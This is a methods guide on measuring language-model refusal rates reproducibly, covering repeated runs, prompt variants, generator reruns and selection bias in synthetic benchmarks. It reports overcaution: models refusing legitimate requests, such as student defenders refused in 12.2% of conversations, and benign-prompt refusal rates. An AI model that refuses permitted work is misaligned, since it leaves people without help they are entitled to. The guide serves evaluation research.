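# How to measure refusal rates reproducibly on synthetic benchmarks: repeated runs at temperature 1, variants per seed, and what to report

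## What is measured, and what it means to repeat the measurement

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and the like, and evaluators count refusals to find out which requests that training leads the models to refuse. A refusal benchmark consists of a set of test prompts, fixed settings under which the tested model answers them, and a *judge*, a model or rule that labels each response as a refusal or not. Writing the prompts by hand is slow, so some evaluators build a synthetic benchmark, in which another language model writes them from a shorter list of starting items.

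Chance can affect a measured refusal rate at several steps. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The *temperature* setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities, and temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. The tested model can therefore refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next. The model that writes the prompts also chooses its tokens at random, so running it again produces a different test. If the judge is a language model, its labels can change too. "Repeat the measurement" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether to rerun the tested model, the prompt generator, the judge, or some combination of them.

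### Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

The line between refusing and answering is blurry. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorts responses into three classes: the model declines or redirects to safety advice, gives limited information with caveats, or answers directly. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four classes, from full refusal to full compliance, then merges them into two. In *RefusalBench*, a test built on biological research prompts, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) adopt an earlier distinction between "cannot" refusals, which reflect a limit of capability, and "should not" refusals, which reflect a policy. Refusal benchmarks are mostly meant to measure "should not" refusals.

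A model that refused everything would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would also refuse legitimate ones. This failure is usually called over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) adopts a definition in which a model over-refuses when it gives no helpful response although a safe and plausible one is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 interactions from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but 12.2% of the conversations ended in outright refusal. The figure was 43.8% for system hardening, the work of closing off a system's weak points.

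Evaluators increasingly report rates for both harmful and benign prompts. Scale Labs' *Fortress* pairs every adversarial prompt with a benign one, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies their release) gives separate results for 300 election prompts that violate its usage policy and 300 benign ones.

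The second rate can change the assessment of a model. Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models and found that Grok 4.20 separated their risk tiers best but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. On the project's public leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence subtracts the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on prompts a model should refuse. The resulting index is +0.01 for Mistral Large 3, which refuses almost nothing, and would be zero for a model that refused everything.

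### From a starting item to a refusal rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model refuses innocent requests that sound like requests for help with a crime. The evaluator lists starting items, called *seeds*, such as "someone wants to open a lock they own but has no key". A generator model turns each seed into several prompts, called *variants*, such as "The key to my garden shed snapped off. How do I get the padlock open without wrecking the door?" The evaluator sends each variant to the tested model and passes the response to the judge, which returns a verdict. Each additional response to the same prompt is a *repeat*. A *generation run* is one complete pass of the prompt-writing pipeline over all seeds. If the evaluator saves the prompts and reuses them unchanged, they form a *frozen benchmark*.

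The shed prompt's *refusal probability* is the share of responses that would be refusals if the evaluator sent the prompt a million times under the same settings. If that probability is 0.3, the evaluator can't observe it directly, because a single response shows only a refusal or an answer. The *refusal rate* is the share of responses that the judge labels as refusals, averaged over the whole benchmark, so it depends on which labels count as refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the fraction of scored prompts whose response is labelled a direct or indirect refusal. Counting only direct refusals would give a lower rate for the same responses.

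A refusal rate from one run is an estimate. Its *standard error* is the expected size of the chance error in that estimate, and it has no definite value until we specify what it means to repeat the measurement.

### "Seed" and "iteration"

The word "seed" has no settled meaning among evaluators. Larsen tests each prompt with "random seeds" 42 to 46, which are numbers that initialise the random draws when the model generates text. Changing the number produces another response to the same prompt. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool that generates whole evaluations automatically, the seed is a configuration file that holds the description of the behaviour, example transcripts and the choice of models. The same post also uses "seed instructions" for a scenario, which is close to the starting item in the lock example. The number is best called a *random seed*, always in full,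 and the file a *seed configuration*, so that "seed" by itself can refer to the starting item.

"Iteration" is also ambiguous. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use it for repeated runs of one model on the same input. Someone who works on a prompt generator may mean another generation run, and Gupta and colleagues also use the word for revising the configuration until the sample prompts look right. So a methods section that reads "five iterations with different seeds" could describe five responses to each prompt or five newly written benchmarks, and these two procedures measure different errors.

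Standard research terms are ambiguous too, because sources define them differently. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera define reproducibility as the same model giving similar findings on new data. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's definition, which *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts, a result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it using the original authors' materials. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses "reproducibility" for consistency across rewordings of a question and "repeatability" for consistency across runs of the identical prompt. It is therefore safer to state what changes between measurements and what stays the same.

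### Five ways to repeat the measurement

For a synthetic benchmark there are five levels, and each lets more things change than the one before.

| Level | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge again | Verdicts | Responses, prompts, seeds |
| 2. Sample again | Responses and verdicts | Prompts, seeds |
| 3. Write new variants | Wording of the prompts, and all that follows from it | Scenarios, seeds |
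| 4. Rerun the generator | Scenarios, filtering and wording, and all that follows | Seeds, seed configuration |
| 5. Draw new seeds | Everything from the seeds onward | The description of the kind of request |

The tested model and its settings stay the same at every level. If a provider updates the model between two runs, the second run measures a different model.

Suppose the model's response to the request about the shed recommends bolt cutters, declines to explain how to open the padlock without damage, and suggests a locksmith. At level 1, the evaluator submits this saved response to the judge twice and gets "refusal" the first time and "answer" the second. The change comes from the judge, since the tested model's response stayed the same. Among prompts to which a model had given five byte-identical responses, Larsen found that the judge still returned mixed labels for 9 of 154 with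 Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 does not guarantee consistent verdicts. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at that setting, though those items were not refusals.

At level 2 the evaluator sends the shed prompt again, word for word. If the probability of refusal is 0.3, ten repeats will usually produce around three refusals, but sometimes as few as one or as many as five. Weidener and colleagues collect five responses per prompt this way.

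At level 3 the generator rewrites the shed request from scratch. One new variant mentions a grandfather's shed and a lost key, and the model nearly always answers it. Another expresses the same need but asks how to "bypass" the padlock, and the model refuses it most of the time. A single word can plausibly make that much difference, since in Campbell's data refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a legitimate request contained terms such as "exploit", "bypass" or "payload". *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* includes this level of variation in its dataset, with two paraphrases for each of 300 base requests.

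At level 4, the whole pipeline runs again from the same list of seeds. The lock seed that earlier produced a shed may now produce a bicycle chained up at a station, and the filter that removes near-duplicates may discard a different set of prompts. Gupta and colleagues note that their tool produces different scenarios when a user runs the same seed configuration twice.

At level 5 the evaluator replaces the lock seed itself, for example with "someone wants to get rid of a wasps' nest". The new and old benchmarks then share only the description of the kind of request both were meant to contain.

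Repeating the measurement at a higher level also repeats every level below it, because new variants need new responses and new responses need new verdicts. If the refusal rate moves from 14% to 17% between two generation runs, the evaluator cannot tell from the difference alone whether the prompts were harder, the responses varied by chance or the judge was inconsistent. Separating these causes requires repetitions at the lower levels as well. Gupta and colleagues did this for behaviours other than refusal, with separate tests of re-judging a transcript, repeating a scenario, perturbing it and regenerating the whole suite.

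The measured variation should grow with every level when averaged over many prompts, but it may not for particular prompts. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, which compares the meaning of answers to questions about bird flu, found GPT-5 more consistent across rewordings than across repeats of an identical prompt for 13 of 15 questions. It found no detectable difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The rewordings were chain-of-thought versions, which ask a model to reason step by step, and that alone may have made the answers more consistent.

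### A stable verdict and a stable average

Imagine two frozen benchmarks of 200 prompts, both with a long-run refusal rate of 10%. In benchmark A, every prompt has a refusal probability of 0.1. In benchmark B, the model always refuses 20 of the prompts and never refuses the other 180. One pass over A will produce about 20 refusals, usually between 12 and 28. A second pass will also produce about 20, but the model will refuse only about two of the prompts both times. In B, the model refuses the same 20 prompts on every pass.

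The *flip rate*, the share of prompts that receive at least two different verdicts across their repeats, distinguishes A from B. With five repeats per prompt, it is about 41% for A and zero for B. A flip rate is close to meaningless without the number of repeats, because each further repeat gives a prompt another chance to flip. With 20 repeats, the rate for A would be about 88%.

Larsen's measurements show that a model can refuse more often than another and still be less consistent. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models and collected 20 responses per prompt from each, spread across four temperatures. Qwen3 8B had the highest refusal rate, 92.5%, but its responses to 27.7% of the prompts flipped among his three labels. Gemma 3 12B had a lower refusal rate, 78.5%, and a lower flip rate, 18.4%. At temperature 1 alone, with five responses per prompt, flip rates ranged from 12.6%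 to 23.6%.

Larsen concludes from these figures that evaluators who use different random seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. They certainly could about a given prompt, but the inference is much weaker for the average refusal rate, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. Even if each of the 876 prompts had a 50% chance of being refused, a single pass would typically miss the long-run refusal rate by only about 1.7 percentage points, and responses to most of his prompts were far more consistent than that. The ranking of two models whose refusal rates differ by one point could still change between runs.

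The kind of stability an evaluator needs depends on how the results will be used. A developer who wants a list of wrongly refused prompts to train on needs stable verdicts, and in a case like benchmark A, a single pass would produce a list determined mostly by chance. Someone comparing the refusal rates of two models can tolerate verdicts that flip between runs. In their work on labelling political texts, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose counting a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even if individual items differ. They also warn that a steady aggregate score can hide labels that keep changing, and that a few of these can matter a great deal to an analysis that builds on them, a concern that also applies to refusals.

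### Stable and wrong

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, distinguishes reliability, which is consistency under repetition, from validity, which is measuring the intended thing. Its example is a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not valid. Repeating a measurement at a given level won't expose an error that every run shares.

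Harish Gupta encountered such an error in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*. Four models received 400 inadequate prompts (ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical), and only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a cascade of refusals on the ambiguous ones. When he sent each prompt in its own session, he found that this apparent trait of the model came from having sent the prompts one after another in a single thread. More repeats in the same thread would probably have reproduced the cascade.

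Synthetic prompts can miss refusals that real users encounter. In Campbell's data, requests for help with log analysis, a defensive task with little attack-like vocabulary, were never refused. A generator that writes harmless security questions in similarly clean language would produce a refusal rate near zero on every run, while models kept refusing real defenders. The categories used to score responses can also hide behavior. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models tended to hedge and then partly help on the study's riskiest tier of prompts. A judge that can only choose between "refused" and "answered" cannot record this pattern.

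### Which repetition a claim needs

"The model refuses 14% of these 200 prompts" is a claim about a frozen benchmark, and levels 1 and 2 are enough to test it. "The model refuses 14% of the prompts that this generator produces from these seeds" is a broader claim, and testing it requires new variants and new generation runs, because the 200 prompts are only a sample of what the generator could have produced. "The model refuses 14% of harmless requests that sound criminal" is broader still and can be tested only with new seeds.

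*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for ordinary question sets. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error margins because they have to allow for the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A synthetic benchmark adds a claim between these two, because its generator can be run again on the same seeds.

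Repeating every frozen prompt 100 times would estimate the 14% refusal rate for those 200 prompts to within a fraction of a percentage point. For harmless requests in general, the repeats would remove only the error from sampling responses. The error from the choice of seeds would stay as large as before. Even with new seeds, the results generalize only to the source of those seeds. If a language model writes them, the refusal rate describes the requests that model generates, which may not be the ones people send.

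## Writing several variants of each seed

Suppose a model refuses the request about the garden shed. From that one prompt, an evaluator can't tell whether the model would refuse anyone with a broken padlock key or whether the wording, perhaps "wrecking", triggered the refusal. Four more prompts that express the same need in other words help distinguish these explanations. If the model refuses all five, the request itself is the likely cause. If it refuses two and answers three, the wording may matter.

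When a model refuses some variants of a seed and answers others, the wording may be the reason, but chance can produce the same pattern. Suppose the model refuses each of the five variants of the lock seed with probability 0.4, while it always refuses two variants of the wasps' nest seed and never refuses the other three. With one response per variant, both seeds give two refusals out of five on average. With five responses per variant, the wasps' nest variants give 5, 5, 0, 0 and 0 refusals, and the lock variants give something like 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2. Detecting the effect of wording therefore requires both variants and repeated runs.

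Variants also make the average refusal rate depend less on how the generator happened to phrase each request, but they are no substitute for more seeds. Suppose a benchmark of 200 prompts has 40 seeds with five variants each. Variants of one seed tend to get similar verdicts, so we learn less about harmless requests in general from five ways of asking about a padlock than we would from five different requests.

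### Paraphrases and changed conditions

A paraphrase keeps everything that should affect whether the model answers: what the user wants, why they want it, who they are, and what a complete answer would contain. Asking about a neighbour's shed instead of one's own is a different request, even though the wording is nearly identical, and the model might be right to refuse it. Prompts that change the stated purpose, risk or context are a separate test condition and need their own refusal rate.

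*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested the effect of adding a prefix claiming legal authority, such as that of a lawyer or a supreme court, to requests to small language models, and found that refusals rose. To check that the authority claim caused the rise, the researchers reworded the prefixes without changing their length or style and tried them on 200 requests. Llama refused almost the same number with either wording (11 and 12 for the lawyer, 15 and 16 for the supreme court). Apertus went from 34 refusals to 57 for the lawyer and from 29 to 55 for the supreme court. Refusals with the reworded prefixes stayed far above the level without a prefix, so the conclusion that the authority claim raises refusals looks sound. The size of the effect is much less certain, since rewording alone changed Apertus's refusal rate by 11.5 and 13 percentage points, which a test with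 a single wording would not have shown.

Two prompts can have similar wording but different purposes. *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, a small informal test, asked four models to rewrite harmful queries as safe ones, with 100 items and three runs. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" raised refusals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but returned degraded or partial output. Because the phrase states a purpose, prompts with and without it belong to different conditions, even though a program that compares texts would rate them as near-duplicates.

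The instruction about how to respond can also be an experimental condition. As part of its analysis of prompt paraphrases, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compares prompts that force an answer with prompts that leave the model free not to give one. Models tended to refuse more when the prompt did not force an answer. On one task, about offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 74.3% of the time under the unforced version. The models are old, but a generator that adds "answer yes or no" to only some variants still changes an experimental condition as well as the wording.

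The software may not keep the two kinds apart. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation of the Bloom tool, calls both "variations". Its "noise" variation changes a user's name or another inconsequential detail, while "emotional pressure" adds urgency or desperation. Five base scenarios with both variations make 15 scenarios. If a model refuses 10% of the base and noise prompts and 25% of the pressured ones, the average over all 15 is 15%. Adding another kind of pressure with the same effect would raise it to 17.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Mixing the two kinds would also make wording appear to matter more than it does, because part of the spread among the variants comes from the pressure. The base and noise prompts can share an average, but the pressured prompts should have a separate one.

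### How Bloom makes variants

Bloom works in four stages. In the understanding stage, a model reads the description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, then writes an account of what the evaluation should measure. In the ideation stage, it writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt (the standing instructions the tested model receives before the user's first message). In the rollout stage, an agent plays the user in a conversation with the tested model. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and another model summarises the whole set.

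A diversity setting controls how many of the scenarios are new. In Gupta and colleagues' example of 50 evaluations at a diversity of 0.2, the ideation model writes ten distinct scenarios and perturbs each one four times, which makes ten groups of five. Another model rated the diversity of finished sets without being shown the setting, and its ratings followed the setting closely.

They then compared repeats with variants. One experiment ran each of 50 scenarios five times, and the other ran five variants of each of ten base scenarios. In both, scores varied most for scenarios with middling averages and were steady for those that nearly always or nearly never produced the behaviour.

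The scale accounts for part of this pattern. If five whole-number scores from 1 to 10 average 9.8, they must be four tens and a nine. If they average 5, they could be five fives, or two ones, a three and two tens. A middling average allows a large spread but doesn't require one, so finding a large spread is still informative. With refusals, the probability of refusing determines the spread. If that probability is *p*, the standard deviation of a verdict is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, 0.3 when *p* is 0.1, and zero when the model always or never refuses. Repeats of a refusal test will therefore vary most at middling refusal rates, whatever the model is like.

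Applying the result on variants to refusals is an inference. Bloom scores behaviours in general, but the post names reasoning unfaithfulness, self-preservation and delusional sycophancy (playing along with a user's delusions) as the ones in its work on variance, so its curves can't provide a figure for refusals. Wording probably matters most for requests near the border between answering and refusing, and hardly at all for plainly harmless ones, such as a request for a soup recipe. If so, an evaluator learns more from extra variants of the lock seed than from extra variants of a seed that the model answers every time.

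The comparison is also hard to carry over because Bloom's rollout agent, by default, writes a new opening message from the scenario each time and adapts to the tested model's replies. Running a scenario again therefore changes the wording, which is closer to writing a new variant than to sampling again. In the other experiment, each variant seems to have had only one rollout, so the spread among variants also includes chance variation between runs. A refusal benchmark can keep the wording fixed with Bloom's static single-turn option, in which the user configures the ideation agent to specify exact prompts and the rollout agent to use them verbatim. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom's automated generation can't guarantee a change of exactly one word between test cases. For a test of single words, such as "open" against "bypass", it is safer to edit the prompts by hand or fill in a template.

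### Prompts that differ on purpose

Many refusal benchmarks vary their prompts to measure the difference in refusals. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, divides 542 biology prompts into a set that models should refuse and a set they should answer.

The biological *RefusalBench* matches its prompts more closely. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts in 47 bundles of three, covering eight kinds of protein-design task. The prompts in a bundle set the same kind of task, but each uses a protein from a different risk tier: a human protein with no biosecurity flag (benign), a protein from a more dangerous organism (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from an organism under special controls (dual-use). If a model refuses the dual-use prompt and answers the benign one, the type of task can't explain the difference.

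The results show why the three prompts should not be averaged as if they were paraphrases. The table gives the refusal rates Weidener and colleagues report for four of the 19 models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
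| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |

Grok's overall refusal rate of 46.3% does not describe its behaviour on either the benign or the dual-use prompts. An evaluator who mistook the three prompts in each bundle for paraphrases would also conclude that Grok is extremely sensitive to wording, when it is mostly responding to risk.

Prompts are hard to match perfectly. Weidener and colleagues state that only the target and its regulatory classification change within a bundle, but in the sample bundle they print, the benign prompt asks for a protocol and names one structure-prediction tool, while the dual-use prompt asks for a methodology and names another. They found no significant difference in prompt length between tiers and no technical keyword that appeared in only one tier. Wording could still affect refusals in a particular bundle, though differences unrelated to the tier should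 roughly cancel over 47 bundles. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that without direct tests of paraphrases, refusals triggered by keywords remain a possible explanation. Writing several paraphrases at each tier would test this. Three per tier would increase the 141 prompts to 423 and let the evaluator compare the spread within a tier with the difference between tiers.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) also named their benchmark *RefusalBench*, but it concerns "cannot" refusals. It tests whether a model declines to answer when the documents supplied with a question are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. They made 1,600 test items from 100 answerable questions in the Natural Questions dataset, using 176 ways to introduce a flaw. The model should still answer when the flaw's intensity is low, and refuse when it is medium or high. Labelling every variant with its expected behaviour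 is good practice for any refusal benchmark, because it reveals variants that change the condition being tested and might otherwise be mistaken for paraphrases.

### What "Forbidden Science" counted

*Forbidden Science* (Noever and McKee, 2025) tested four models on scientific questions, most of them about controlled substances. Its abstract reports "decreasing response consistency, from 85% with single prompts to 65% with five variations". These figures seem to measure the effect of paraphrasing directly, but they may not mean that refusal verdicts match only 65% of the time when the same question is asked five ways.

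The method doesn't support that reading. Noever and McKee took a question, replaced its verb ("explain" became "describe", "detail" or "discuss"), and sent one, three or five versions to the model *simultaneously*. They measured a "response success rate", which they connect with the quality of the output, and the cosine similarity between responses, a measure of how alike two texts are. To save money, they ran this part on local models such as Mistral 7B. In their main test, Mistral attempted to answer every question, so there were hardly any refusals that could vary between versions. However, one chart caption mentions a 30% variation in Mistral's refusals, which is hard to reconcile with that result. The 85% figure for a single prompt also suggests that they did not count agreement, which requires at least two verdicts.

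So the fall from 85% to 65% suggests at most that a small model does worse when it receives several near-identical questions at once. It is not evidence about how often a paraphrase flips a refusal. To measure that, an evaluator has to send every variant in a separate conversation, judge every response, and compare the verdicts.

### Writing and checking the variants

Before generating variants, the evaluator should list what every variant of each seed must keep. For the lock seed, the list could have four items: the user owns the lock, the key is lost or broken, the user wants the lock open, and the model should help. Names, places, sentence order, tone and length may change. The generator then writes more candidates than the benchmark needs, because some will fail.

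The next step is to remove near-duplicates. Two variants that differ only in a comma are effectively the same prompt, which then counts twice in the average. The usual tools for finding near-duplicates compare either shared words or meanings, using embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together) for the latter. It makes more sense to compare shared words within a seed, because good paraphrases have the same meaning by design. A strict filter on meaning would delete them and keep the variants that had drifted from the request. Between seeds, it makes more sense to compare meanings, because a match shows that two supposedly different seeds have produced the same request. Pairs that deliberately differ in one loaded word should be exempt from both checks.

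A reviewer should check that each remaining candidate keeps the seed's meaning and expected answer. Suppose the generator writes "How do I get a padlock off a garden shed without leaving marks?" The prompt no longer says that the shed belongs to the user, and "without leaving marks" sounds like concealment. A reviewer who compares the prompt with the list for the lock seed will notice that ownership is missing, and can reject the prompt or move it to a separate condition for unstated ownership.

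Such drift is common even with a strong generator. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to change one feature of a request at a time, such as the requester's motive or the facts to leave out, while preserving the rest. The model refused to rewrite 40 of the 200 requests, and only 116 of the 160 rewrites passed a check that they had changed only the intended feature. Across eight models given the original and edited versions, refusal rates changed most when a request to do something became a question about whether doing it would be acceptable. That edit looks like a mild rephrasing, and a generator told to "ask this differently" could easily make it by accident.

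A second language model can do much of the checking, preferably one that didn't write the variants. In experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, models approved 91.0% of their own variants of the Natural Questions items but 82.1% of other models' variants, though Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own. The researchers therefore kept a variant only if every verifier approved it. An expert then reviewed 180 of the remaining variants from each of their two datasets and passed 93.1% and 88.3%, so about 7% and 12% were still faulty. In a 200-prompt benchmark, a 12% fault rate would mean 24 faulty prompts, nearly as many as the 28 refusals in a 14% refusal rate. A person should read at least a random sample of the accepted prompts, and 200 is few enough to read them all.

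Finally, the evaluator should save every rejected candidate with the reason for rejecting it. The invented figures below are for a benchmark of 40 seeds, where the generator kept writing variants until each seed had five accepted ones.

| Outcome | All 40 seeds | The 10 seeds that sound most criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Generator refused to write it | 12 | 11 |
| Near-duplicate | 31 | 8 |
| Meaning changed | 24 | 9 |
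| Expected answer changed | 13 | 10 |
| Accepted | 200 | 50 |
| Total candidates | 280 | 88 |

For the ten seeds that sound most criminal, 43% of the candidates failed, compared with 22% for the other thirty. The accepted variants of those ten seeds are probably milder than the ones the generator would have written without refusals and filters, so the benchmark will tend to underestimate the refusal rate. An evaluator who has recorded the failures can see this pattern and write the missing prompts by hand or try another generator. Because the steps produce readable files, Meridian Labs recommends reviewing the generated scenarios, removing unrealistic ones, and then leaving the files in place for later runs. Evaluators should add or remove prompts before the tested model sees any of them. Weidener and colleagues froze their 141 prompts before they evaluated any model.

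### Filtering by the tested model's refusals

Keeping only the prompts that the tested model refuses inflates its measured refusal rate if the evaluator reuses the screening responses. An evaluator might filter this way to avoid spending money on harmless prompts that every model answers. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each with a refusal probability of 0.1. Screening will produce about 100 refusals. If the evaluator keeps those prompts and reuses the screening responses, the refusal rate is 100%. New responses to the same prompts would put it at about 10%, because the filter selected the prompts purely by chance.

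When refusals are stable, new responses don't remove the bias. Suppose models X and Y each always refuse 100 of the 1,000 candidates, or 10%, and ten of the refused prompts are the same for both. On a benchmark made of the prompts that X refused, X's refusal rate is 100% and Y's is 10%, however often the evaluator repeats the test.

A study that selects prompts because a model refused them has to correct for that selection. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at whether models answer a smaller request after refusing a larger one. One of its experiments rewrote refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and counted how many prompts the model answered on all four retries. Even if rewriting had no effect, the model would answer some prompts all four times by chance. A prompt with a refusal probability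 of 0.1, for example, has a 66% chance of four answers in a row (0.9⁴). The study therefore used the original prompts' refusal rates to calculate the share expected by chance, and compared its results with that. It concluded that changing what the user asks for does remove the refusal.

Filtering can also lower the refusal rate. If the tested model also helps verify that prompts are harmless, it may reject the same prompts it would refuse from a user, which removes those refusals from the benchmark. The same can happen if the tested model generates the variants and refuses to write some of them. Muhamed and colleagues used some of the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, as verifiers. They also drew their Natural Questions items from questions that all the frontier models in the study had answered correctly. This treats those models alike and makes it easier to attribute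 a failure to the added flaw, but the resulting rates apply only to questions that were easy for all of them.

The cleanest solution is to choose variants by content alone and accept that many will never produce a refusal. If the budget requires a harder set, the evaluator can screen candidates with models outside the comparison, name those models, and report how many candidates they removed. The refusal rate on the harder set then applies only to prompts that the screening models refused. To estimate the rate on everything the generator wrote, the evaluator can test a random sample of the unfiltered candidates.

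## Running the prompt generator more than once

Running the generator again at temperature 1 produces a different benchmark, even with the same seeds and instructions, because each sampled token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. For example, if the generator writes "bicycle" instead of "garden shed", the rest of the prompt may be set outside a station at night, where the request sounds more like theft.

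*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that writes safety benchmarks on demand, and gives the prompts that three runs produced for one narrow topic, ambiguous satire about culture and religion. The first run produced a comedian's request for gentle jokes about wedding traditions, the second a question about why a meme mocking cultural dress codes is funny, and the third a request for a satirical headline about a festival where people dress up as stereotypical religious figures. Deniz and colleagues treat the three prompts as tests of the same capability, but a model could easily answer the first and refuse the third.

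### A shift that more variants do not remove

Such differences become a problem when something pushes all the prompts in a run the same way. If they were unrelated from prompt to prompt, they would mostly cancel over 200 prompts, because some new prompts would be more likely to provoke a refusal than the old ones and others less. In its understanding stage, for example, Bloom writes one account of the behaviour, which it reuses in later stages. If the account in one run describes users as people trying to get past a barrier, prompts throughout that run may use words such as "bypass". If the next run's account describes people with a household problem, its prompts will be milder.

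Suppose the tested model would refuse 17% of all the prompts that could follow from the first account and 12% of those that could follow from the second. Writing 25 variants per seed instead of five in the first run gives 1,000 prompts. Their refusal rate will be closer to 17%, but no closer to the average over all the accounts the generator might have written. Only further runs, each with a new account, average out the differences between accounts, and averaging four runs just halves the typical error those differences cause in a single run.

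The size of the shift depends on how the pipeline calls the generator. If each variant comes from a separate call and the calls share no sampled text, little can push a whole run in one direction. If the generator writes many prompts in one response, the earlier prompts are in its context as it writes the later ones, so a hostile tone at the start can spread.

*ELTEX* (Razmyslovich, Murasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes generating messages in large batches for training data rather than a refusal test. The researchers gave GPT-4o ten real social media messages at a time, asked for 100 new ones about attacks on blockchain businesses, and removed near-duplicates. At temperature 0.8, between 60% and 70% of each session's messages remained after this filter. These figures don't measure overlap between sessions. Part of the variation came from shuffling the real messages before each session.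 With the same variation, a benchmark pipeline would keep between 168 and 196 of 280 candidate prompts, and the filter could also change the mix of topics.

### Bloom's three suites

For their published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each combination of 16 models and four behaviours, a total of 192 suites and 19,200 conversations. For each suite, they calculated the elicitation rate, which is the share of rollouts that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. The error bar is the standard deviation of the three rates. They describe the variation between suites as generally low.

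That error bar combines the differences between suites in scenarios, conversations, the tested model's responses and the judge's scores, so it can't show which matters most. In a separate experiment with five repetitions, results for self-preservation varied more than those for the other two behaviours. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to longer conversations and to the use of GPT-5 as the judge, because its scores for an unchanged transcript fluctuated far more than those of Claude models. A wide error bar therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator wrote an unusually hard or easy set of scenarios.

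A narrow spread between suites doesn't rule out a shift shared by all the rollouts in a suite. If a model shows a behaviour in half of all rollouts, and the rollouts are independent, chance alone gives the rates from suites of 100 rollouts a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Adding a shift that varies between suites with a standard deviation of 3 points would raise the total to only 5.8 (√(5² + 3²)). Three suites are too few to distinguish a standard deviation of 5.8 points from one of 5.

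This hardly matters for most of Bloom's comparisons, because the models' scores are far apart. In the chart in Anthropic's announcement of the tool, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% for delusional sycophancy and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 88%. But most of the GPT models score between 53% and 61% for self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour options tied to themselves. With three suites of 100 for each model, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 4 points even without any shared shift, so most of their ranking could be due to chance.

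### Replacing the generator

An evaluator should keep results from a different prompt generator separate from repeated runs of the same one, because switching generators changes how the refusal rate is measured rather than repeating the same measurement.

Gupta and colleagues had four models write sets of 100 questions for a test of political bias, and repeated each configuration three times. All four models covered a similar range of topics. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model and Kimi K2 wrote significantly more conservative-leaning ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions asking for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Adding two politically charged examples to the instructions made the questions more charged in both directions. Gupta and colleagues give conflicting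 results on the generator's reasoning effort. They report in the main text of their post that it had no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but in the appendix that switching extended thinking off spread the questions almost evenly across the political spectrum.

This experiment classified the questions but didn't compare tested models' scores on them, so it shows that the choice of generator changes the test, but not how much scores would change. A refusal benchmark could be very sensitive to that choice, since a generator that tends to use neutral wording will probably lead to fewer refusals from the same seeds.

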